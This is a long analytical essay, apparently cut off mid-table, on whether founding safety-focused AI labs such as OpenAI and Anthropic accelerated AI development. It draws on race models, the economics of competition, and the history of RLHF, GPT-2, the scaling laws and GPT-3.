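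By 2026 Amodei no longer relied on one company's lead and wanted governments and rival labs to coordinate. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. Anthropic had, on its own, delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to his post, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

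### Safety research needs the strongest models

Anthropic gave the need to do safety research on large models as a major reason for its existence. It argued in *Core views* that models change in kind as they grow, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their claims, which small models can't do well enough to be useful. The company wrote that researchers have to develop large models themselves to study their internal workings or change how they learn. Ordinary customer access to another company's model would not be enough.

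The value of this research depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic described three possibilities. If safety is easy, what the company does matters fairly little. If it is hard but solvable, the research could determine whether AI is developed safely. If it is practically impossible, the company's job is to prove that and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions can prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

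In that last case, Anthropic would be building powerful models partly to show that nobody should build more powerful ones. This could make sense, because the evidence may have to come from such models. But the warning has to come in time, and Anthropic said that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed.

But researchers can study a strong model without owning the company that trained it. Alexander pointed out that DeepMind and OpenAI already had two of the biggest safety teams, and that the companies funded them well and gave them the latest models. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access", and by November it had begun working with them. If a lab can offer this to outsiders, safety researchers could in principle have asked for it instead of founding a lab.

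The founders' best reply is that a company can withdraw the access it grants, or ignore the people who have it. Anthropic's founders had all the access they could want at OpenAI but came to believe they could not influence how the company used its models. Anthropic also argued that research does little good unless an organisation knows how to build it into real systems quickly.

Both points support having some control over a large model. They don't show that the model must be the best in the world, since one slightly behind the frontier would probably reveal many of the same problems. Anthropic warned only against confining careful researchers to systems "far behind the frontier". So this argument supports staying near the frontier but doesn't by itself justify pushing it forward.

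### A race to the top

Amodei hopes that a careful and successful lab will raise standards at its rivals. He calls this the "race to the top", in which a company shows that some responsible practice is compatible with commercial success. Recruits, customers and journalists reward the company, and other companies copy the practice. He says the term does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

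For example, Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

For this to work, outsiders have to be able to see the practice and care enough to reward it. The lab also has to be successful enough that its rivals notice. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" here, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

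The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives that tension more weight in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He considers Anthropic's standards far too low to justify this. He also points out that Amodei accepts that the race to the top works from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit.

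Competition can also lower standards. Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic's case for itself did not discuss incentives. In a note titled *Anthropic*, he wrote that the founders, funders and staff would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also asked why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

Amodei's recruitment story partly answers the last question. A rival will adopt a practice if it gains more from the recruits the practice attracts than it loses by adopting it. This makes rivals more likely to adopt easy improvements, such as publishing more about risks. Delaying a model by a year would lose them far more than a few good engineers are worth, so recruitment is least likely to spread the standards that matter most to someone worried about speed.

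Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He can also cite a recent example of OpenAI following Anthropic, on embedded evaluators, which Altman soon promised to admit too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) describes this as directly mirroring Amodei's first step. The response was quick and welcome, but a company can admit evaluators without giving up any of its lead.

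### Only the builders are heard

Governments have to take some notice of a company that builds AI, though they may largely ignore a philosopher who warns about it. The founder of a successful lab knows the technology, employs many of the experts and can say, against his own financial interest, that it needs rules. Alexander thought that friendly companies might even help draft regulations that slowed everyone down. As a "sort-of-libertarian", he disliked big companies writing rules for their own industry, but he would accept it if necessary.

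Grace calls this kind of influence "clout from complicity". She is sceptical of it because the usual argument for AI risk is that a superhuman system would pursue unacceptable goals whatever the values of the person who switched it on. She admits she would still give up a lot to be in the room.

Influence also comes with a commercial interest. Outlook India noted that when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft papers for its stock market listing. Soon afterwards, critics objected that a draft federal bill Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices would override state laws on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that Anthropic wanted any override to be narrow and to come with a strong national standard, and that it would revise the wording. Mowshowitz responded in *Anthropic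 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard, and he thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had offered the draft as a starting point.

Companies generally prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, and Anthropic may also believe that the national rule would be safer. Legislators can't easily tell which motive shaped a given clause, so they have to discount what the company tells them, even though it may know more than anyone else.

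Leaders of frontier labs can also get a hearing without getting the policy they want. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's plan, but President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than any lab had asked, proposing a law to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. They did not need a frontier lab to represent them, though warnings from people inside the labs had helped make the subject urgent.

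### The neglected alternative

All five arguments compare building AI with standing aside while others build it. In her 2022 essay, Grace drew attention to a third option, actively trying to slow AI down. In her experience, people worried about AI often agreed that they shouldn't speed it up, but dismissed slowing it down almost without discussion.

She thought this was a double standard. The same people had spent over a decade on a hugely ambitious project, designing a perfectly good superintelligence. When that proved hard, they rejected the alternative because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She thought it far from obvious that coordination was harder than making superintelligence safe.

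Grace suggests ways to slow AI down without a world treaty, including persuading funders and researchers to move to less dangerous work, restricting the supply of computing power, and agreeing in advance on precautions. Labs could also publish less of what helps their rivals. She thinks even a short delay could be valuable, since one extra year gives humanity eight billion person-years to do something useful. Politics and public opinion can also change a good deal in that time.

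Alexander had worried that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends in the labs and make enemies of AI researchers. Grace answers that many of those researchers are worried too, since the median researcher in surveys gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity. She also asks who "we" are in these discussions, arguing that if the AI safety community can't press for a slowdown without losing its friends in the labs, other people can.

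The harder problem is China, which American regulations don't cover. Alexander thought an agreement with China would be very difficult. When he raised this with policy experts, they asked whether it would be harder than making superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point. Grace (2023) later questioned whether the contest is an arms race at all, arguing in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, whereas here the winner may be the AI.

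Grace claimed only that slowing AI down deserved serious thought, and did not show that it would have worked. Even so, if the founders never compared starting a lab with using the same money and talent to slow AI down, their case for starting one is much weaker. Amodei came to support a slower pace in 2026, but still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

### New labs out of distrust

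One careful lab at the frontier could, in principle, achieve the aims of all five arguments. Its staff could do the research, set an example for rivals and advise governments. A second lab is necessary only if its founders don't trust the first, and founders of new labs have repeatedly distrusted existing ones.

OpenAI grew out of distrust of DeepMind, Anthropic grew out of distrust of OpenAI, and two more labs followed. In March 2023 Musk, who had broken with OpenAI by then, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A few months later he launched xAI as a rival to OpenAI and Google. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, half a year after voting to dismiss Altman, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

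In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander had already complained that besides failing to fight AI companies, AI safety advocates "keep creating them and leading investment in them". He could see DeepMind as an attempt to avoid a race, but not OpenAI, because its creation had probably started one.

The founders' distrust was often reasonable, but it gave them all a reason to hurry. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, the group that left OpenAI to start Anthropic believed that training a frontier model would keep getting more expensive, so they would have to leave soon to compete.

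### How reasonable founders produce a race

A simple game in Grace's essay helps explain the pattern. Two labs each decide whether to build powerful AI, and a lab loses 1 unit by building. If either lab builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each lab loses 10. If there is no disaster, a lab that built alone takes 10 from the other.

A lab that builds alone therefore has an expected payoff of −1 − 5 + 5 = −1, while the other lab loses 10 whether or not there is a disaster. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each has an expected payoff of −1 − 5 = −6.

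Suppose that each founder believes their own lab is more careful and would run only a 20 per cent risk if it built alone. Building alone then looks much better, at −1 − 2 + 8 = 5. The other numbers stay the same if the founder still expects a 50 per cent risk when a rival builds alone or both labs rush. The table gives lab A's expected result first and lab B's second, each as its own founder sees it.

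| What the labs do | Both founders expect a 50% risk whoever builds | Each founder expects a 20% risk from their own lab alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A builds | −1, −10 | 5, −10 |
| Only B builds | −10, −1 | −10, 5 |
| Both build | −6, −6 | −6, −6 |

When the founders agree about the risk, each lab does best by copying the other, so both could safely hold back if each expected the other to. Once each founder has more confidence in their own lab, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it gives 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back and −6 instead of −10 if the rival builds. Both labs therefore build and end up at −6, although both could have had 0 by holding back. With these numbers, a founder needs only to believe that their own lab would run a risk below 45 per cent for building to be the better choice in both cases.

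Neither founder has to be vain or dishonest for the two to end up in a race. Even if each lab really would be careful on its own, the founders would still race because the other lab exists.

The decision to build also depends on distrust. The table's loss of 10 for holding back assumes that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how Musk felt about DeepMind. If a founder thought that a rival's safe success would mean a loss of only 1, the average loss from holding back while the rival built would be 5.5. That is slightly better than the loss of 6 from joining in, so the founder would stay out.

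The numbers are invented, and a real lab can do more than build or hold back. Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival ignores safety completely, AI without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. The best choice in that case is to put everything into safety and let the reckless rival win, because the shared safety work makes its AI much safer. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, but it shows that a reckless rival is not always a reason to race.

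Whether the labs can stop racing also depends on what their founders believe. If the founders agree about the risk, a credible promise from each side could be enough. If each trusts their own lab more, each would gain by breaking the promise, so someone else has to enforce it. Amodei's 2026 plan has the same difficulty. He wants companies in democratic countries to limit the pace together, but says some forms of coordination would be legally challenging without government support.

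## How can one more lab speed up AI, or fail to?

A new lab does not always speed up AI, even if its founders believe they are in a race, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did. It does so only if it adds useful effort to the field, leads other labs to add some, or tries something that nobody else would have tried for a while. It can also take people and chips from labs that would have used them just as well.

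### What a new lab adds

A new lab's money speeds up AI if its backers would otherwise have spent it outside AI. This is hard to know even for one donor. Musk gave money to OpenAI after he failed to buy DeepMind, so some of that money might have gone into AI research anyway. Likewise, the chips a new lab rents add to AI research only if no other AI lab would have rented them.

A new lab can also prove that an approach works. Research groups usually divide their effort among several ideas, most of which fail. One public success shows rivals which idea to pursue and helps their researchers persuade managers to pay for a larger version. This saves rivals time even if the lab keeps the technical details secret, and if it publishes its methods, they can also skip many of the experiments.

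Fear of losing may make rivals hurry too. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when a company announces a breakthrough, its competitors feel pressure to respond quickly with releases of their own, and often cut short planned safety evaluations. Google's response to ChatGPT is the usual example. But releasing an existing model sooner gives customers the capability sooner without, by itself, making the next model arrive any earlier. Research speeds up only if the release brings in money or useful feedback, or if the company also enlarges its next project.

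Finally, a new lab may attempt things that established companies neglect. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) summarises the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a monopolist gains less from inventing than a newcomer does, because a new invention would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. By this argument, a company with a very profitable search engine has less reason than a start-up to build something that might replace search.

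The monopolist's incentives change, however, once a newcomer threatens to enter. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist who invents first keeps the whole market, while a newcomer who invents first has to share it. Two competing firms usually earn less between them than one monopolist, so the monopolist has more at stake. If both arguments apply to AI, a small lab could start work that a large company had no reason to do, and the large company might then spend far more on it than the small lab could.

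### What a new lab takes away

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that frontier labs compete for the same capital, computing power, talent and data. When a researcher leaves DeepMind for OpenAI, for example, the field does not grow. More labs bidding for a limited number of people should also raise pay, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes "ever-growing pay packages" for leading researchers.

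The limited supply of researchers and chips matters less over time, because high pay attracts people from other fields and large chip orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. A new lab probably adds less to AI progress in its first year than its size suggests, and more after several years.

Labs also duplicate each other's work. If two labs each train a large model and learn the same lesson, the field has spent resources on that lesson twice. Griffith and Van Reenen mention less duplication as one reason a market with fewer firms might support more innovation. Some duplication is useful, since a second attempt at an uncertain experiment may succeed where the first failed, but a second attempt achieves little if it fails for the same reason as the first.

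Competition may also make everyone more secretive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secrecy would make public debate about the risks harder. But secrecy would also slow the spread of methods between labs. A lab that publishes its early work could speed up the field for a few years and then slow it down, if its success persuades everyone else to stop publishing.

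The same paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries. Those programmes differed enormously in size and skill, so one more could still matter. In 2017, only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met Open Philanthropy's description of a leading lab.

### The patent race

Economists add up these effects with a simple model, the patent race, in which several firms invest in research and the first to succeed wins a prize. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and later papers used such races to study how the number of firms affects the speed of research.

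The simplest version leaves out the firms' decisions about how much to invest and assumes that each lab has a constant yearly rate *h* of success, independent of the others. Together, *n* labs then have a rate of *nh*, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(*nh*) years. If *h* is 0.1, a single lab has about a 9.5 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year, and the expected wait is ten years. A second lab cuts the wait to five years. Later labs save much less time, with the third saving another 20 months and the tenth only about six weeks.

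But new labs rarely add a whole lab's worth of effort. If the second lab hires half of the first lab's staff and nobody else, and each lab's rate is proportional to its staff, each has a rate of 0.05, so the combined rate is still 0.1 and the wait is still ten years. If the second lab instead adds 30 per cent to the original effort, the wait falls to about 7.7 years.

| What the second lab does | Combined yearly rate | Expected wait |
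|---|---|---|
| It does not exist | 0.10 | 10 years |
| It doubles the total effort | 0.20 | 5 years |
| It only splits the first lab's staff | 0.10 | 10 years |
| It adds 30% new effort | 0.13 | 7.7 years |
| It adds 30%, and the first lab expands by half in response | 0.18 | 5.6 years |

The numbers are illustrative, but most of the dispute about acceleration is about which row is closest to the truth. Someone who thinks OpenAI mainly hired people who would have done the same work at Google will choose the third row, or the last row if they think it also frightened Google into spending more.

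The example also shows that a lab can win the race without speeding it up. Each lab's chance of finishing first equals its share of the combined rate. If the second lab gets all its staff by taking half of the first lab's, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but the expected date does not change.

Dividing the same staff between two labs could speed up AI or delay it, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. If staff had similarly diminishing returns, two half-sized labs would each have a rate of about 0.071, and would together cut the wait to 7.1 years without hiring anyone new. But if success requires one enormous training run, both labs may be too small for it, and the split would cause a delay. That possibility became more realistic as frontier models grew more expensive.

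The simple race model also leaves out everything that labs accumulate. Its constant rate means that a lab is no closer to success after nine years of work than on its first day. Firms in the model also cannot adjust to events. Reinganum, who developed a later version of the patent race, argued that a realistic model must let firms change their spending as uncertainty resolves.

Outside trends, such as the growing supply of compute, may matter even more. In the simple race, halving the effort doubles the wait. But in Gan's model, cutting the share of compute that labs spend on research from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens an 18-month period to only 22.1 months, because the supply of compute keeps growing and a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage. If cheaper and more plentiful chips drive most progress, as this result suggests they might, an extra lab will save less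 time than its share of the effort implies.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model of an AI race deals with how cautious the teams are, not when AI arrives. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

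The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The three researchers look for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that fraction is more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. A higher *µ* raises it, because capability then matters more and a team gains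 less by cutting safety.

With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The researchers were surprised to find that information can increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team can be careful and still stay ahead only if it has a comfortable lead. Otherwise a close rival could overtake it by dropping precautions. Extra teams generally add to the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less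 likely to win against many others.

This model contains no dates, so it is not evidence that more labs mean faster AI, though people sometimes cite it that way. The lab with the highest score wins, and the model would be the same whether the race took two years or fifty. In the model, an extra lab usually makes the winner less careful, so a critic of OpenAI or Anthropic could use it to argue that they did harm even if they did not speed up AI.

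Less caution makes a race faster only if safety work delays more capable models. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that it does. In the paper, developers have to complete a fixed number of steps, and those who ignore safety complete them faster and at lower cost. If they work 1.5 times as fast, for example, they finish a nine-year project in six years. But skipping safety work may save no time if that work also makes the model more reliable and easier to improve.

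### Newer race models

Some models from 2025 and 2026 do include speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also increases total speed, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed.

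This weakens the argument that a new lab changes nothing if it only takes staff from an existing one. Suppose the original lab had a fifth of its staff working on safety, and after the split both labs cut this to a tenth. The share working on speed rises from 80 to 90 per cent, and the ten-year wait falls to about 8.9 years, even though nobody new has joined the field. The effect would be smaller, or reversed, if the people who left cared more about safety than their old employer did, as Anthropic's founders said they did.

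Gan's model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, that period lasts 27.7 months with two competing labs, 18 with three, and 14.6 with four or five. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

In this model, a new lab speeds up AI through rivalry for a commercial prize, which leads the labs to move compute from serving customers to research. The share of compute the labs use for research rises from 11 per cent with two labs to 50 per cent with three and 95 per cent with four. A fifth lab does not raise the share further, because the model reserves the last 5 per cent for safety research. The newcomer takes no chips from its rivals and does not help them directly.

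Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would use half of their compute for research, so these figures are not forecasts. The direction of the effect also depends on how risk adds up. If each extra lab adds a fixed amount of risk, labs may do less research as their number grows. The model starts at a point where AI already does much of the engineering, so we can learn little from it about what one more lab did in 2015 or 2021.

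In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. This seems to contradict the idea that publishing methods speeds up the field. But the model treats the labs' shared progress as the average of their efforts, so they gain nothing by combining different discoveries, which is the main way publication helps rivals in practice.

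A second lab can also affect how far AI development goes without making anyone work faster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop. Going further increases the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. The leading firm never stops earlier than a monopolist would, and may stop later. When the risk is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If the firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

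Openness therefore helps in this model, because stopping is safer for a lab that knows its rival has stopped. It hurts in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, because a lab that knows a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed at any time. When the hazard is low, it can be an equilibrium for both to race, and two tied firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown permanently.

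A two-player model can compare one lab with two, but it can't show what a third adds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes its two-player race as suited to the United States and China, but acknowledges that the real race may also involve companies and smaller states. This limit matters for OpenAI because it entered a field that already had several large competitors.

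*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from people to the evidence from equations. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, though their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. A new lab usually starts behind, and if it does well it leaves an older lab behind, so its entry could make either lab less careful. But participants in a simplified game don't have safety teams, regulators or a company to lose, so real labs may behave differently.

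### Does competition speed up innovation in other industries?

The best-known study of the question found that competition speeds up innovation to a point and then slows it down. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) examined 311 companies in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by profit margins, since firms with strong rivals can't charge much more than their costs. Innovation formed an inverted U when plotted against competition, with its peak where margins were about 5 per cent.

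Innovation can also change competition, for example when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues accounted for this by using policy changes that had little to do with any industry's inventions, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the creation of the European single market, and they still found the inverted U.

Their explanation depends on how close the firms are in technology. Firms with equally good technology innovate to escape competition, because getting ahead relieves the pressure on their profits. Stronger competition discourages a firm that is far behind, because it expects to lose the profit from catching up almost immediately. More competition therefore tends to increase innovation where competition is weak and reduce it where competition is already intense.

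Later results vary. Griffith and Van Reenen report that competition reduced innovation in a study of American firms but increased it in a study of Spanish firms. Innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But a study of American cartels found more innovation while the cartels operated than after the authorities suppressed them, possibly because higher profits paid for research. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the average effect of competition is more often positive than negative.

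This gives some reason to expect a new lab to speed up AI, especially if it is nearly as good as the leader and the leader had few serious rivals. We can't work out from this how large the effect would be. The British study compared industries with different profit margins and didn't measure what happens when one firm enters. In 2022 Anthropic had nothing to sell, so it had no profit margin. Patents are also a poor guide to when an AI capability arrives, since labs may publish a method or keep it secret instead of patenting it.

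AI also differs from most industries in how much it depends on outside investors. Low profits discourage innovation partly because they leave less money for research, but a lab can keep spending heavily without making a profit if its investors hope for enormous returns later. Intense competition might therefore not slow the lab down as the right-hand side of the inverted U suggests.

### What would acceleration look like?

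Theory doesn't settle whether a new lab speeds up AI, so we have to look at what happened at particular labs. If a new lab sped up AI, we would expect to see most of the signs in the middle column of the table below.

| What to check | If the new lab sped up AI | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Its money and chips | Without it, they would have gone to uses outside AI | Another AI lab would have had them |
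| Labs that lost staff to it | They found replacements and the field grew | They cut back by about as much as the new lab gained |
| Its first successes | Rivals changed direction or raised their budgets soon afterwards | Rivals continued with projects they had already started |
| Its published methods | Rivals used them and had nothing equivalent | Rivals had similar methods or ignored them |
| Its choice of projects | It pursued ideas that others had neglected | Several labs were already pursuing the same ideas |
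| Other labs' publications | They published about as much as before | They published less, so methods spread more slowly |
| The general pace of progress | It rose by more than cheaper chips can explain | It stayed on its earlier trend |

A company's internal plans from before and after a rival's success would be better evidence than its public statements, because executives may describe a hurried response as a long-standing plan. The general pace of progress is the weakest guide to whether a new lab sped up AI. It could rise because chips improved or because investors independently became more interested in AI, and it could stay on trend even though it would have slowed without the new lab.

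When a rival matches a new lab's model within a few months, it is also easy to misjudge how much time the new lab saved. The rival may have been about to build a similar model anyway, in which case the new lab saved very little. Or it may have quickly copied the new lab's work, without which the capability might have been years away. To tell which happened, we need to know when the rival started work and how much it was spending before it saw the new lab's results.

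## Did OpenAI bring large language models forward?

The argument that safety-minded people sped up AI rests mostly on their work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, before several of them left to found Anthropic. They worked on large language models, which learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and can then answer questions or write code. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj blamed effective altruists for two breakthroughs, training on human feedback and the discovery of scaling laws, and called both essential "for building the dangerous thing", but conceded that all of this might have happened anyway. Whether it would have, and when, depends largely on what Google and DeepMind were doing in the same years.

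### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good behaviour, but for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. In 2017 Paul Christiano and his colleagues showed that a program could learn the formula from people. A person watches two short clips of the program at work and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that fit those choices. If it gives clip A a score of *a* and clip B a score of *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. The first program then practises against these scores, which takes far less human attention than having people judge everything it does, and people judge new clips as it improves.

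With about 900 such comparisons, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method also worked on Atari games, with people judging less than 1 per cent of what the program did. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI wrote the paper with Jan Leike and Shane Legg at DeepMind, among others. DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, therefore had the method from the beginning, and any lead OpenAI later gained from it came from applying it sooner.

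In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language took more than twice as long as he had planned. A first attempt in mid-2017, on an older type of network, did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, then built a team that finished a working version in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the work of putting it into them.

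The result was commercially valuable. OpenAI reported in March 2022 that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

### GPT-2 and the Microsoft deal

Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind almost every later language model, in June 2017. A year later, OpenAI's Alec Radford used it for GPT-1, which learned from a large collection of books before it was trained on specific tasks. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that Radford's work on GPT-1 had "no relationship to alignment".

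OpenAI's safety researchers became involved with GPT-2. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values meaningfully with people, and GPT-1 was too weak. Radford gathered more text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, the last with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version until November because it feared misuse. So safety research was one of the reasons for building GPT-2, and that research required a more capable model than anyone had.

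GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise the money for GPT-3. In early 2019 Microsoft's executives were ready to invest in OpenAI, but Bill Gates was not. OpenAI's game-playing program and robotic hand had not impressed him, and he wanted an AI that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and Hao reports that this swayed him just enough for the deal to go through.

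Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic from within the AI safety community, infers that Microsoft might not have invested $1 billion in OpenAI if OpenAI had scaled more slowly. He says his case is one-sided. The inference is reasonable, but Bill Gates was just one holdout and no longer ran Microsoft, so the company might have invested without his support.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020 ten researchers at OpenAI published a paper on how language models improve as they grow. Four of them, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. The team measured a model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next word, and found that it follows a power law. If a model has *N* parameters and enough data, its loss is proportional to *N*^−0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, whether the model is small or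 large. A similar law with an exponent of −0.05 applies to computing power, if the developer uses it as efficiently as possible.

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. But the improvement was predictable across a huge range of sizes, which made it easier to justify an expensive model before anyone had trained it. By the same law, a model with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 should have about 30 per cent less loss. The law did not predict what such a model would be able to do, and its abilities turned out to be surprising.

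henryaj argues that without the scaling laws nobody would have had the appetite for training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. That probably gives one paper too much credit. A group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had reported similar regularities in December 2017. OpenAI's version was also partly wrong, because it led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from. DeepMind corrected this in 2022, and Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that the correction cut the compute cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third. OpenAI was the first to act on a scaling law at great expense, which was harder to do than finding one.

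### Ten thousand chips for GPT-3

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then the most powerful available for training. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train a single language model. Until then, a model trained on a few dozen chips had counted as large, and doctoral students at leading American universities considered ten chips a luxury.

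Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that the plan would work. Some argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and the other leaders supported him for different reasons. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling Transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted the biggest possible gamble.

Amodei's own reason for building larger language models was to gain a lead that OpenAI could use to make them safe. He accepted that they could worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2, but concluded that the company should scale as fast as possible and not release the result immediately. This was an early version of the argument for keeping careful labs ahead, and it depended on OpenAI keeping the model to itself. Instead, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and began offering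 access to the model through a commercial service in June.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without further training. Rethink Priorities estimates that compute cost about $12 million for the final training run and about $49 million for the whole project, including experiments and failures. Google's parent company spent $26 billion on research and development in 2019, so the whole project would have cost it less than 0.2 per cent of that budget.

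### When did rivals have similar models?

Google and DeepMind also had many language models. The table compares each of the main ones with the nearest OpenAI model and gives the time between them. The last column matters most, because a rival's model shows what would have happened without OpenAI only if its makers weren't copying OpenAI.

| OpenAI's model | Rival | Time after OpenAI | Was it a response? |
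|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | Google's BERT, October 2018 | 4 months | Partly. Google matched one version to GPT-1's size for comparison |
| GPT-2, February 2019 (1.5 billion parameters) | Nvidia's Megatron, September 2019 (8 billion) | 7 months | Yes, Nvidia based it on GPT-2 |
| GPT-2 | Google's T5, October 2019 (11 billion) | 8 months | Probably not. It continued Google's earlier work |
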